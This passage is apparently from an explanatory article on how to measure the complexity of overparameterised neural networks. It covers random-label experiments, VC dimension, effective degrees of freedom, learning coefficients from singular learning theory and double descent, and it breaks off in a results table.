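# Model complexity in overparameterised neural networks: effective theory, generalisation bounds and double descent

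## Why is it hard to say how complex a large network is?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A computer tunes the parameters until the function reproduces a set of examples, such as photographs paired with the names of what they show. Statisticians have long used the number of parameters as a rough gauge of a model's complexity, meaning its ability to fit whatever data it receives, and have expected models that are too complex to predict badly. Large neural networks often have many times more parameters than examples and can reproduce every example exactly, yet they still predict well on new ones. Researchers have therefore proposed several other measures of complexity, but these disagree, partly because they measure the complexity of different things.

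### Networks, training and error

A neural network is made of neurons, small functions that each multiply every incoming number by a weight, add up the products and a constant, and pass the sum through a fixed curve. One common curve, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The width n is the number of neurons in a layer, and the depth L is the number of layers. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and P is the number of parameters. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a textbook that applies the methods of theoretical physics to networks, Roberts, Yaida and Hanin (2021) write the whole network as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the list of all P parameters.

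The parameter count P grows quickly. For example, a network might sort colour photographs of 28 by 28 pixels into ten classes. With three colour values per pixel, each photograph has 2,352 numbers. One layer of 512 neurons between input and output needs 2,352 × 512 weights and 512 constants, and the ten outputs need 512 × 10 weights and 10 constants. This gives P = 1,209,866 for a network that practitioners would consider tiny.

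Training begins with random parameters. A loss function then scores how far the network's outputs lie from the correct answers, or labels. For N training examples with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, the squared loss is

ℒ(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)²

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient ∇ℒ, which lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter, and moves every parameter a little way downhill:

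θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇ℒ(θₜ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Most programs use stochastic gradient descent, which computes the gradient on a small batch of examples at a time.

Training error is the average error on the N examples used for tuning. Test error is the average error on fresh examples from the same source. In classification, the error is usually the share of wrong answers. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. A small gap is not enough for success, because a network that guesses at random on both sets of examples has a gap of zero.

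A network is overparameterised when P exceeds N. It interpolates when it fits every training label exactly. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so the small network above has about 24 parameters per image.

### The classical expectation

Occam's razor is the maxim that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that explains the observations. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin note that people in machine learning usually read it as advice to prefer the model with fewer parameters, and expect that model to have the smaller generalisation gap.

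Curve fitting shows where the expectation comes from. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, work through the case of a smooth S-shaped curve that one tries to recover from a few noisy measurements, using polynomials of higher and higher degree. A polynomial with very few coefficients cannot follow the curve at all: it underfits. One with many coefficients starts to follow the noise in the measurements: it overfits. For squared loss the two failures add up exactly. Averaged over many imagined training sets of the same size, and at any given input,

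expected test error = (average prediction − true value)² + variance of the prediction + variance of the noise

The first term is the squared bias, and it tends to shrink as the model gains coefficients. The variance measures how much the prediction jumps about from one training set to another, and it grows. In ordinary least-squares fitting with P coefficients and N samples, where P is at most N, the variance at the training inputs averages σ²P/N, with σ² the variance of the noise. At P = N the fit reproduces the noise in full, and between the measurements it can swing far more widely than that. Test error therefore traces a U as the model grows, and the classical advice is to stop near the bottom. (Beyond the point of interpolation test error often falls a second time, a pattern with the name double descent, which the classical picture leaves out.)

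Statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when training error is a fair guide to test error, expresses Occam's razor in terms of sets of functions. The model class of a network is the set of all functions it can produce with some setting of its parameters. The capacity of the class is its ability to fit arbitrary labels. If the capacity is low for the amount of data, a theorem called a generalisation bound guarantees that the gap between training and test error is probably small. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, stress that this version of the razor doesn't assume that the world is simple. A low-capacity class seldom fits data well by luck, so a good fit is evidence of a real pattern.

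Generalisation bounds can guarantee that a sufficiently simple model class will generalise well, but no theorem states that a rich class must generalise badly on a particular problem. The theory shows only that good generalisation from a rich class can't be guaranteed in advance for every problem. The prediction that models with more parameters than training examples (P > N) would overfit was a statistical intuition that the mathematics only partly supported.

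### Networks that fit random labels

By the mid-2010s, networks with tens of millions of parameters were beating every other method at recognising images, so some part of the forecast had to be wrong. One promising explanation was that an architecture might be able to express almost any function while gradient descent reaches only a small subset of simple ones. The size of that subset is the network's effective capacity, and if it were small, the classical account would still hold. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 retrospective, describes cautious optimism at the time that theorists would soon find the sense in which trained networks are simple.

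In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested directly whether standard networks have low effective capacity. They gave each CIFAR-10 training image a label picked at random from the ten classes, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane". Then they trained standard networks on these images with the same settings they had used for the correct labels. No rule connects the images to their random labels, so a network of low effective capacity should have failed to fit them.

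The networks fitted them almost perfectly. The table gives the error rates without explicit regularisation (the usual methods for discouraging overfitting). Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which pass small filters across the image. The other two connect each neuron to every neuron in the next layer. All five reached zero training error on the true labels. Random guessing gives a test error of 90%.

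| Network | Parameters | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 14.25% | 0.00% | 90.22% |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 18.00% | 0.00% | 89.88% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 23.93% | 0.18% | 90.14% |
| Fully connected, 3 layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 47.61% | 0.00% | 89.52% |
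| Fully connected, 1 layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 49.49% | 0.66% | 89.39% |

The networks took only about 1.5 to 3.5 times as long to reach zero training error on random labels as on the true ones. They also fitted images made of random pixels. When Zhang and colleagues scrambled only a fraction of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the fraction grew. So a network can learn the pattern that remains and memorise the exceptions at the same time.

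On ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of random labels and classified 0.11% of test images correctly, about the rate expected from guessing. The network did not interpolate the random labels, but the experimenters had not adjusted any settings for this harder task. With the true labels and no regularisation, the same network classified 59.80% of test images correctly.

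Regularisation does not limit the network's capacity enough to explain why it generalises either. Data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (switching off random neurons during training) together cut the ImageNet test error substantially, to 22.16%. But with weight decay and dropout, the network still fitted 91.18% of random labels. However, the small AlexNet failed to converge on random labels when trained with weight decay.

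A short theorem in the same paper makes the result less surprising. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and 2N + d weights can match any labels on N distinct inputs of d numbers each. The construction projects the inputs onto distinct points on a line and places one neuron's threshold just before each point. The leftmost point then activates one neuron, the next activates two, and so on, so one can choose the output weights one after another to match each label. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, cropped to 2,352 numbers each, this takes 102,352 weights, less than a tenth as many as the smallest network in the table has. The theorem shows only that such weights exist, but in the experiments ordinary training found weights that fit the labels.

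Suppose a theorem guarantees that the gap stays below some amount g(C, N) whatever process produced the labels, where C is a complexity measure that depends on the architecture, the training procedure and the images but not on the labels. C has the same value in both runs. With random labels the small Inception network has a gap of 90 percentage points, so g must be at least that large, and the theorem therefore also allows a 90-point gap on the true labels, where the real gap was 14. This rules out explanations of this kind based on the standard measures of capacity, or on uniform stability, which measures how far a training procedure's result can shift when one example changes. These networks do not have a low capacity to fit noise, so that cannot be why they generalise. As Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) put it in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, a network's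 training performance alone may therefore reveal "nothing at all" about its performance on new examples.

The theorems of learning theory remain true, but their conditions do not hold here. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces the same behaviour without a neural network, using a polynomial of degree 150 trained with a penalty Σⱼ γʲwⱼ² on its coefficients wⱼ, where γ is greater than 1. The penalty is larger for higher powers of x, so the model uses them only when they are needed to fit the data. The model is flexible enough to fit pure noise exactly, yet it produces a nearly straight line when trained on points near one.

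### Three things that complexity can mean

Wilson's polynomial would count as complex if one looks at the function class, but simple if one looks at the fitted curve. Much of the argument over large networks is likewise about which object's complexity to measure, and there are at least three candidates.

Class richness describes the whole set of functions an architecture can produce. Capacity measures it, and the random-label experiments show that it is high. Function complexity describes the single function f(x; θ*) that a training run produces, where θ* is the list of trained parameters. Wilson measures it by the file size of the compressed network. Ensemble description length describes a population of networks with the same architecture, each trained from a different random starting point. It counts how many numbers are needed to specify the probability distribution of their predictions.

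A network can compute a very simple function even when its class of possible functions is rich. Setting every parameter to zero in the network with 1,209,866 parameters makes its output zero for every photograph. This function is very simple, because "always output zero" describes it completely. Class richness has not changed, since the same architecture can still fit over 99% of 50,000 random labels with other parameter values.

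If we replace the zeros with random draws from a bell curve, class richness is again the same, but this one function becomes very complicated, because reproducing it exactly takes a list of about 1.2 million arbitrary numbers. Describing the population of all networks drawn this way is still easy and takes only the architecture and the width of the bell curve. Similarly, recording one particular run of a million coin tosses takes a million bits, but "a fair coin, tossed a million times" describes the process in one line.

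Conversely, as Sterkenburg and colleagues observe, a class of very low capacity can consist entirely of complicated functions. For example, a class containing only two of the randomly drawn networks can fit almost nothing.

The random-label experiments do not rule out function complexity as a measure, because it can differ between a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels. Any description of a function that reproduces 50,000 random ten-way labels must encode those labels, which takes about 3.3 bits each, or some 166,000 bits in all. True labels follow a pattern that a shorter description may capture. But the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no fact about which functions are simple holds across all encodings, and that calling a trained function "simple" therefore does not explain why it predicts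 well.

In an older example, Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear model to images of handwritten digits and measured its norm, the overall size of its coefficients, which is often used as a proxy for function complexity. Preprocessing the images raised the norm from about 220 to 390 and halved the test error, from 1.2% to 0.6%. By this measure the more complex model performed better, though the preprocessing had also changed the units of the norm. Wilson argues that any description language fixed before seeing the data gives a valid bound, though the bound is loose if the language suits the data badly. This is mathematically correct, but it doesn't explain why training on natural data should produce functions with short descriptions, which is where the two sides disagree.

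Roberts, Yaida and Hanin take complexity to mean ensemble description length. Their effective theory describes a population of trained networks by quantities computed from the data points, and the number of these quantities depends on the number of data points, not on P. By this count, an extremely wide network is simpler than a narrower one of the same depth. For a given architecture and set of images, though, the count is the same for true labels and random ones. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, reject any measure of generalisation that takes the same value in both cases. A short description of the ensemble may therefore make trained networks easier to analyse, but the count alone cannot explain their low test error on real data.

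## Why does counting parameters mislead, and what can be counted instead?

The number of parameters measures complexity exactly in ordinary linear regression with more samples than features. Elsewhere it can understate complexity, since a model with one parameter can fit arbitrary labels on any number of points. It can also overstate complexity, since a model with a thousand parameters can respond to its data as if it had about twenty. Statisticians and physicists have proposed other measures, some of which describe a class of functions, others a single fitted function or a region of parameter space.

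### Where the count is right

Linear regression predicts a label as a weighted sum of P features, the numbers that describe an input. If the rows of a matrix X hold the features of the N training inputs and w is the list of weights, the predictions are Xw. Least squares chooses the w that brings Xw as close as possible to the labels y. When P is at most N and no feature is a combination of the others, the fitted values are

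ŷ = Sy, where S = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

The diagonal entry Sᵢᵢ is how much the i-th fitted value changes when its own label increases by one unit. These entries sum to P.

Their sum determines the generalisation gap. Suppose that every label is a true value plus independent noise of variance σ². The fitted values follow some of the noise in the training labels, so the training error looks better than it should. Measured against fresh labels at the same inputs,

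expected gap = (2/N) Σᵢ Cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ) = 2σ²P/N

Every extra feature widens the gap by 2σ²/N, even if the feature is a column of random numbers.

The result holds because every weight in this model has an effect that no combination of the others can copy. By contrast, *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) mentions a model whose prediction depends only on the sum of its parameters. For example, f(x) = (w₁ + … + w₁₀₀₀)x has 1,000 parameters, but it can produce only the same straight lines through the origin as f(x) = wx.

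### How many labels a class can fit

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, can be used instead of the number of parameters to measure the complexity of a class of functions that label each input 0 or 1. The class shatters a set of m points if it contains a function for each of the 2ᵐ ways to label them. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if the class shatters arbitrarily large sets.

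The class "label x as 1 if x is greater than w" has one parameter, w, and VC dimension 1. It can give a single point either label, but it can never label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0. More generally, classifiers that test whether a weighted sum of P independent features is positive have VC dimension P, which again equals the number of parameters.

A sine wave breaks the link. Consider the one-parameter class

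h(x; w) = 1 if sin(wx) > 0, and 0 otherwise

and the m points xᵢ = 2⁻ⁱ, that is 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Given any labels for these points, set

w = π(1 + Σ 2ⁱ), where the sum runs over the points with label 0

When the whole number w/π is written in binary, multiplying it by xᵢ shifts the binary point i places to the left, so the digit for 2ⁱ becomes the units digit. The added 1 ensures that none of the shifted numbers is whole. For any t that is not whole, sin(πt) is positive if the whole part of t is even and negative if it is odd. The label of xᵢ is therefore 1 exactly when the digit for 2ⁱ is 0, as required. For the labels 1, 0, 1 on the points 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, the recipe gives w = 5π, and sin(5π/2), sin(5π/4) and sin(5π/8) are positive, negative and positive. Since the recipe works for any number of points m, this class has infinite VC dimension.

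The single parameter manages this by storing one label in each of its binary digits. ReLU networks can use the same trick, though only to a limited extent. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with P parameters and L layers satisfies

c · PL log(P/L) ≤ largest VC dimension ≤ C · PL log P

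where c and C are constants that do not depend on the network. The lower bound applies when P is large enough relative to L.

The proof of the lower bound uses a network that stores labels in the digits of its weights. The first layer selects one of q stored numbers, and the later layers read out that number's m binary digits. In its simplest version, the network has 2 + q + 32m parameters and 3 + 5m layers, and it shatters qm points. With q = 10,000 and m = 20, 10,642 parameters can fit any labels on 200,000 points. These weights are chosen by hand, without training.

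Depth can increase the VC dimension of ReLU networks because labels can be stored in the digits of the weights, and extracting those digits takes layers. For networks whose neurons' outputs jump between constant values, the VC dimension grows only as P log P, where P is the number of parameters, regardless of depth. In ReLU networks, the upper bound on the VC dimension also depends on where the parameters are, and is larger when most of them are near the input.

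VC dimension measures the richness of a whole class of functions, which the random-label experiments showed to be high. It gives no information about which of those functions training will produce.

### How strongly the fit responds to the labels

Effective degrees of freedom keep the idea that made the count right in linear regression, the summed response of the fitted values to their own labels. The sum still makes sense when a penalty holds the parameters back. Ridge regression minimises

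‖y − Xw‖² + α‖w‖²

where α sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹Xᵀy

To see what the penalty does, split X into its singular value decomposition, X = Σⱼ dⱼuⱼvⱼᵀ. Each vⱼ is a combination of features, uⱼ is the pattern that this combination traces across the samples, and the singular value dⱼ is the strength of the pattern. The vectors uⱼ have length one and are perpendicular to one another, and so are the vⱼ. Substituting the decomposition into Xw gives

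ŷ = Σⱼ [dⱼ²/(dⱼ² + α)] uⱼ(uⱼᵀy)

Ridge regression thus breaks the labels into patterns and multiplies each pattern by a factor between 0 and 1. To get the total response, differentiate each ŷᵢ with respect to yᵢ and add up the results. Since every uⱼ has length one, the sum is

df(α) = Σᵢ ∂ŷᵢ/∂yᵢ = Σⱼ dⱼ²/(dⱼ² + α)

A direction counts as almost one parameter when d² is far above α, and as almost none when d² is far below α. The expected gap becomes 2σ²df(α)/N.

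Take 2,000 samples and 1,000 features, where 10 directions have d² = 100 and the other 990 have d² = 0.1:

| Penalty α | 10 strong directions | 990 weak directions | Effective degrees of freedom | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 990 | 1,000 | 1.000σ² |
| 1 | 9.90 | 90.0 | 99.9 | 0.100σ² |
| 10 | 9.09 | 9.80 | 18.9 | 0.019σ² |

The model has 1,000 parameters in every row. However, a smaller gap can come with a larger overall error. At α = 10 the fit keeps only about 1% of any pattern in the weak directions. If the true values vary along those directions, losing that signal can add more error than the reduction in noise removes.

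The same sum applies to methods without parameters in the usual sense. A nearest-neighbour method that predicts the average label of the κ closest training points, counting the point itself, gives each label a weight of 1/κ in its own fitted value. Summing these weights over all N training points gives N/κ effective degrees of freedom.

Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, stress that this quantity measures a single learned function, whereas VC dimension covers every function in a class. In ridge regression it is slightly less specific, because the formula contains the inputs and α but not the labels. The count is therefore the same for true and random labels, which leaves it open to the objection that Zhang and colleagues raised against all such measures. In methods that are not linear in the labels, including most neural networks, the response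 can differ between true and random labels.

A more serious limitation is that the in-sample count cannot rank models that interpolate, and these are the models whose success needs explaining. If a model reproduces every training label whatever the labels are, each fitted value changes by exactly as much as its own label. The count adds up these rates of change, so it equals N, the number of training samples. A linear model with 10,000 features and one with ten million both have a count of 2,000 if they interpolate 2,000 samples. Later researchers have extended the count to new inputs, while Allerbo and Schön instead measure how similar a model's features are from one input to the next.

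### How many directions the data determine

In 1992 the physicist David MacKay suggested counting the directions in parameter space that the data pin down. The calculation starts from the Hessian, the P × P matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues hᵢ give the curvature of the loss along P perpendicular directions. If the curvature is high, a small step raises the loss sharply. If it is near zero, the parameters can move a long way with little effect. The effective dimension is

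N_eff(z) = Σᵢ hᵢ/(hᵢ + z)

where z is a positive constant that sets how much curvature counts as high.

For linear regression with half the squared distance as the loss, the Hessian is XᵀX and its nonzero eigenvalues are the dⱼ², so the effective dimension equals the ridge formula when z = α. MacKay interprets the effective dimension in Bayesian terms, using probabilities to describe beliefs about the parameters. Suppose that before seeing any data, our belief about the parameter along some direction is a bell curve with variance 1/z. After we see the data, the variance is 1/(h + z). This is a reduction by a fraction h/(h + z) of the original variance, so the sum of these fractions over all directions counts how many directions the data have determined. For a network, this calculation is approximate because it treats the loss near the trained parameters as a quadratic bowl.

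Maddox and colleagues tested whether moving a network's parameters along the undetermined directions changes its predictions. They trained a network with 2,181 parameters to classify 1,000 points in a plane, then moved its parameters along the 500 directions of lowest curvature by half the length of the parameter vector. The network still assigned every point to the same class. A step about 100 times smaller along the three directions of highest curvature visibly changed the boundary between the classes.

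They also trained versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, at many widths on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. Once the networks were wide enough to bring the training loss close to zero, further widening lowered both the effective dimension and the test loss, even though it added parameters. In a second set of convolutional networks, which varied in depth and width, networks with equal parameter counts had quite different test losses. Among those with low training loss, the networks with lower effective dimension again had lower test losses.

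These comparisons use only training data, which makes them useful in practice. But computing every eigenvalue for a large network takes too much computation, so the ResNet18 figures use only 100 eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue adds less than one to the sum, so the figure for any network must be below 100. The figures are therefore better evidence of how the networks rank than of how many parameters the data determine.

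The main objection is that curvature depends on how one writes the network down. Multiply all the weights into a ReLU neuron by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, and the network computes exactly the same function. For a tiny example, let f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x), with one training input x = 1, the label 1 and the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². At any minimum with positive weights, the Hessian has the eigenvalues w₁² + w₂² and 0. With z = 10, the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give

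2/12 ≈ 0.17 and 100.01/110.01 ≈ 0.91

Both settings fit the label perfectly and make the same prediction for every x. Maddox and colleagues acknowledge the problem, so they compare only networks that use the same parameterisation. This is reasonable when the networks share a training recipe, but it means that the effective dimension describes a small region of parameter space around one trained setting, in the coordinates the programmer happened to choose, rather than a property of the function.

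### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, also studies regions of low loss, but without assuming that they look like bowls. It uses the Bayesian setting. Let φ(w) be the probability density of the parameters before any data arrive, and let L_N(w) be the average negative log-likelihood of the N training samples, a loss that is low when the model gives the observed labels a high probability. The free energy is

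F_N = −log ∫ exp(−N L_N(w)) φ(w) dw

The integral is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over all parameter settings. For large N, Watanabe's theorem gives

F_N = N L_N(w₀) + λ log N − (m − 1) log log N + a bounded remainder

where w₀ is the best parameter setting. The number λ is the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. The first term is the cost of imperfect fit and the second is the cost of complexity. As Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, explain, low free energy means that a region holds much of the probability after the data arrive, so Bayesian learning trades the two costs off. If one region has a loss 0.01 higher than another but a λ lower by 10, it has the lower free energy up to about 9,100 samples. Beyond that the better fit wins.

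The coefficient comes from a volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

With N samples, it is hard to distinguish parameter settings whose losses differ by less than about 1/N. The settings within about 1/N of the lowest loss fill a volume of roughly V(1/N), and minus the logarithm of this volume is λ log N to leading order. Equivalently, halving the loss tolerance ε requires about λ extra bits of precision in the parameters.

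In a regular model, different parameter settings always give different predictions, and the expected loss curves upwards in every direction from its minimum. The loss is approximately quadratic near the minimum, so it rises by ε after a move proportional to √ε in any direction. With P parameters, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum is therefore proportional to (√ε)ᴾ = ε^(P/2). This gives λ = P/2, which is the classical parameter count with each parameter contributing one half.

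Neural networks are not regular. If a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, for instance, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the output. The smallest example is the model f(x) = w₁w₂x when the correct answer is always zero. For inputs of average square one, its excess squared loss is

K(w₁, w₂) = (w₁w₂)²

This loss is zero along both axes, so the best settings form a cross instead of a point. On the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area with K at most ε is

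V(ε) = 4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε))

The power of ε is 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2, whereas P/2 is 1. At ε = 0.0001, the low-loss region fills 5.6% of the square, compared with 0.008% for the regular loss w₁² + w₂².

When the loss is a product of powers like this one, λ is the smallest value of 1/(2kⱼ), where 2kⱼ is the power of wⱼ. For example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ has λ = 1/4. Other losses first need a change of coordinates that turns them into such products near each minimum. Mathematicians have known since 1964 that this change exists for a wide class of functions, but finding it is usually very hard. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) shows that finitely many transformations are enough for any polynomial in two parameters. Exact values for larger models remain rare. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*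 (2026) instead gives a formula for an upper bound when the activation function is smooth (real-analytic), which excludes ReLU.

Watanabe's original coefficient is a property of the whole model class together with the source of the data. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) points out that one rarely has access to a global minimum of the loss. Lau and colleagues therefore defined a local learning coefficient, which uses only the volume inside a small ball around a given minimum. Like MacKay's effective dimension, it describes a region of parameter space, but it doesn't change under a smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Near the minimum, such a change can stretch volumes by at most a fixed factor, so the power of ε stays the same. Rescaling the weights of a ReLU neuron therefore doesn't change the local learning coefficient.

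A low coefficient does not imply a simple function. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a one-parameter model

f(x; w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x)

where f₁ is a simple function such as f₁(x) = x, and f₂ is a random lookup table. The simple function has λ = 1/2. The lookup table has λ = 1/16, because near w = 0 the loss grows only as w¹⁶. This model needs less precision to express the table than to express the simple function. The coefficient thus measures how hard a solution is for a particular architecture to specify, which can differ from how hard it is to describe in general.

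In Bayesian learning, λ also determines the expected excess loss on new data, which is λ/N to leading order, or P/(2N) in a regular model. No comparable theorem covers networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, though Lau and colleagues conjecture that λ plays a similar role there.

### Estimates in real networks

Computing V(ε) directly is impossible with millions of parameters. Lau and colleagues instead let the parameters wander at random near a trained setting w* and record how far the loss rises. Their estimate is

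λ̂ = Nβ (average of L_N(w) − L_N(w*))

where the average runs over settings w drawn with probability proportional to

exp(−NβL_N(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²)

The constant β controls how freely the parameters vary, and its theoretically recommended value is 1/log N. The constant γ pulls the parameters back towards w*. The program draws the settings using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to every step of stochastic gradient descent.

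A quadratic loss shows what the estimate measures. Along a direction with curvature h, the parameter varies around w* with variance 1/(Nβh + γ). Adding up the average rise in loss over all directions gives

λ̂ = ½ Σᵢ hᵢ/(hᵢ + γ/(Nβ))

This is half of MacKay's effective dimension with z = γ/(Nβ). When the pull is weak, every curved direction contributes the correct amount, one half. A strong pull shrinks the contribution of directions with low curvature, which makes the estimate too small. It also reintroduces some dependence on the choice of coordinates, although Lau and colleagues confirmed experimentally that their estimates stayed stable under rescaling.

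The estimator was tested on deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row with no ReLU between them. These networks can compute only linear functions, but their low-loss regions are complicated, and mathematicians have worked out the exact coefficients. The estimates came close to these theoretical values in networks of up to 100 million parameters.

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) points out that the comparison was less exact than it looked. The known value was the smallest coefficient among the best settings, so it gave only a lower limit on the coefficients of the randomly generated settings in the test. Hitchcock and Hoogland instead built settings whose own coefficients they could compute. Settings that produce the same function can have different coefficients, which confirms that the coefficient is a property of a region of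 parameter space and not of the function.

They compared five samplers on networks of up to about 100 million parameters. All five estimated the coefficient λ correctly on average at some step size. At those step sizes, however, a substantial share of plain SGLD runs broke down numerically. Plain SGLD also underestimated λ at the settings where it was lowest. Two variants that adapt the step size to each parameter were accurate over a wider range and ranked pairs of settings in the right order more often, though they overestimated λ at more typical settings.

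No theorem explains why stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) works here. Existing proofs that SGLD converges to the intended distribution require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance in weight space. The loss of a deep linear network with L layers is a polynomial of degree 2L in the weights, so this condition fails when there are two or more layers.

The true coefficient is unknown for practical networks, so researchers check estimates of it indirectly. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries over part of the previous step) all went with lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even though most of the networks had reached a training loss of about zero. This supports using the coefficient to distinguish good interpolating solutions from poor ones, which the in-sample degrees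 of freedom cannot do. But the training settings changed each time, so the experiment does not show that the lower coefficient caused the better accuracy.

Barajas-Solano (2026), in *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained a small network to solve the heat equation. The estimate was about 9.5 for several batch sizes, two learning rates and different random starting points, although the trained parameters differed widely. The paper reports 20,601 parameters, but the architecture it describes, with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, would have 2,751. The estimate is far below half of either count (P/2). It also depended on the noise level σ assumed in the likelihood. Reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 raised the estimate slightly, and σ = 0.01 often produced negative values. Negative values are impossible at a true minimum, so they mean that the sampler had found parameters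 with lower loss.

Low estimates are hard to interpret when the true value is unknown. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), the estimates for polynomial models fell below the theoretical values on every set of inputs. The paper attributes the shortfall to extra flat directions that arise when the inputs are restricted. An estimator that misses directions of low curvature would produce the same shortfall, so the shortfall alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

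The largest test so far used Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text in the same order. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) rounded the weights to a limited number of values and found the smallest number that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. Coarse rounding should be harmless if a low-loss region is large, so models with a low λ should need fewer values. Across models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the required number rose almost linearly with the estimated λ over long stretches of training (R² of 0.98 or more, where 1 is a perfect linear fit).

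The fits leave out some training checkpoints, and both quantities generally rise during training, so a close correlation is less surprising than it looks in the figure. When the models were instead compressed by replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones, the relation was looser, and in the largest model it flattened out late in training.

Urdshals and colleagues obtain estimates in the hundreds for models with up to billions of parameters, which they list as unrealistic, and the results change with β. The theoretically recommended β was too small for stable estimates, so they used Nβ = 30 and γ = 300. In the quadratic formula above, this corresponds to z = 10, so directions with curvature well below 10 would hardly count, which may partly explain the low estimates. For now, the estimates are more useful for comparing checkpoints of one model under fixed settings than for measuring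 how many parameters a network effectively uses.

One alternative is to estimate the volume itself rather than the rate at which it shrinks. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) does this with a few samples, whereas SGLD needs many passes through the data. The method can also define the volume by how much the network's predictions change instead of by its loss, so it applies to networks that are not at a minimum. But rescaling the parameters changes the volume at a fixed tolerance, so the method lacks the invariance that distinguishes the learning coefficient from curvature.

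## What causes double descent, and does it depend on how complexity is measured?

As a model gains parameters, its test error often falls, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training label, and then falls again. This pattern, called double descent, also appears in linear regression, where the peak occurs because fitting the noise in the labels at the threshold takes very large weights. Researchers still disagree about whether the peak is related to complexity, because some measures of complexity rank models differently from their parameter counts.

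### The experiments

*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) gave double descent its name. Its clearest case used random Fourier features, which amount to a two-layer network with a fixed, random first layer. Training adjusts only the output weights, so it is linear regression on the random features. On 10,000 MNIST handwritten digits with no added label noise, test error followed the classical U-shaped curve as the number of features grew, then peaked at 10,000 features, where the classifier had no predictive ability. With more features, test error fell below the bottom of the U, and it was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features.

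Fully connected networks with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits, showed a similar curve. Each digit has ten output values to fit, making 40,000 in all, and the threshold appeared near 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden neurons. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, gave a third example. Their complexity increased first through more leaves on a single tree and then through more trees.

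Earlier work had already found the peak. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites much older experiments on linear classifiers that varied the number of training samples instead of the number of features, and early theoretical results by the physicist Manfred Opper and others. Belkin and colleagues suggest that few people had noticed the peak because statisticians usually worked with a small, fixed set of features or regularised their models, and because the peak is narrow enough to miss in neural networks.

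In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for the peak in modern networks by varying the width of ResNet18 and of a five-layer convolutional network, and the size of transformers. In some runs they added label noise, so that at 20% noise each training image had a one-in-five chance of carrying a random wrong label. The table shows some of their results.

| Data | Network | Added label noise | Peak as the network grows | Peak as training continues |
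|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | None | No | No |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 10–20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, trained with SGD | None | No | No |
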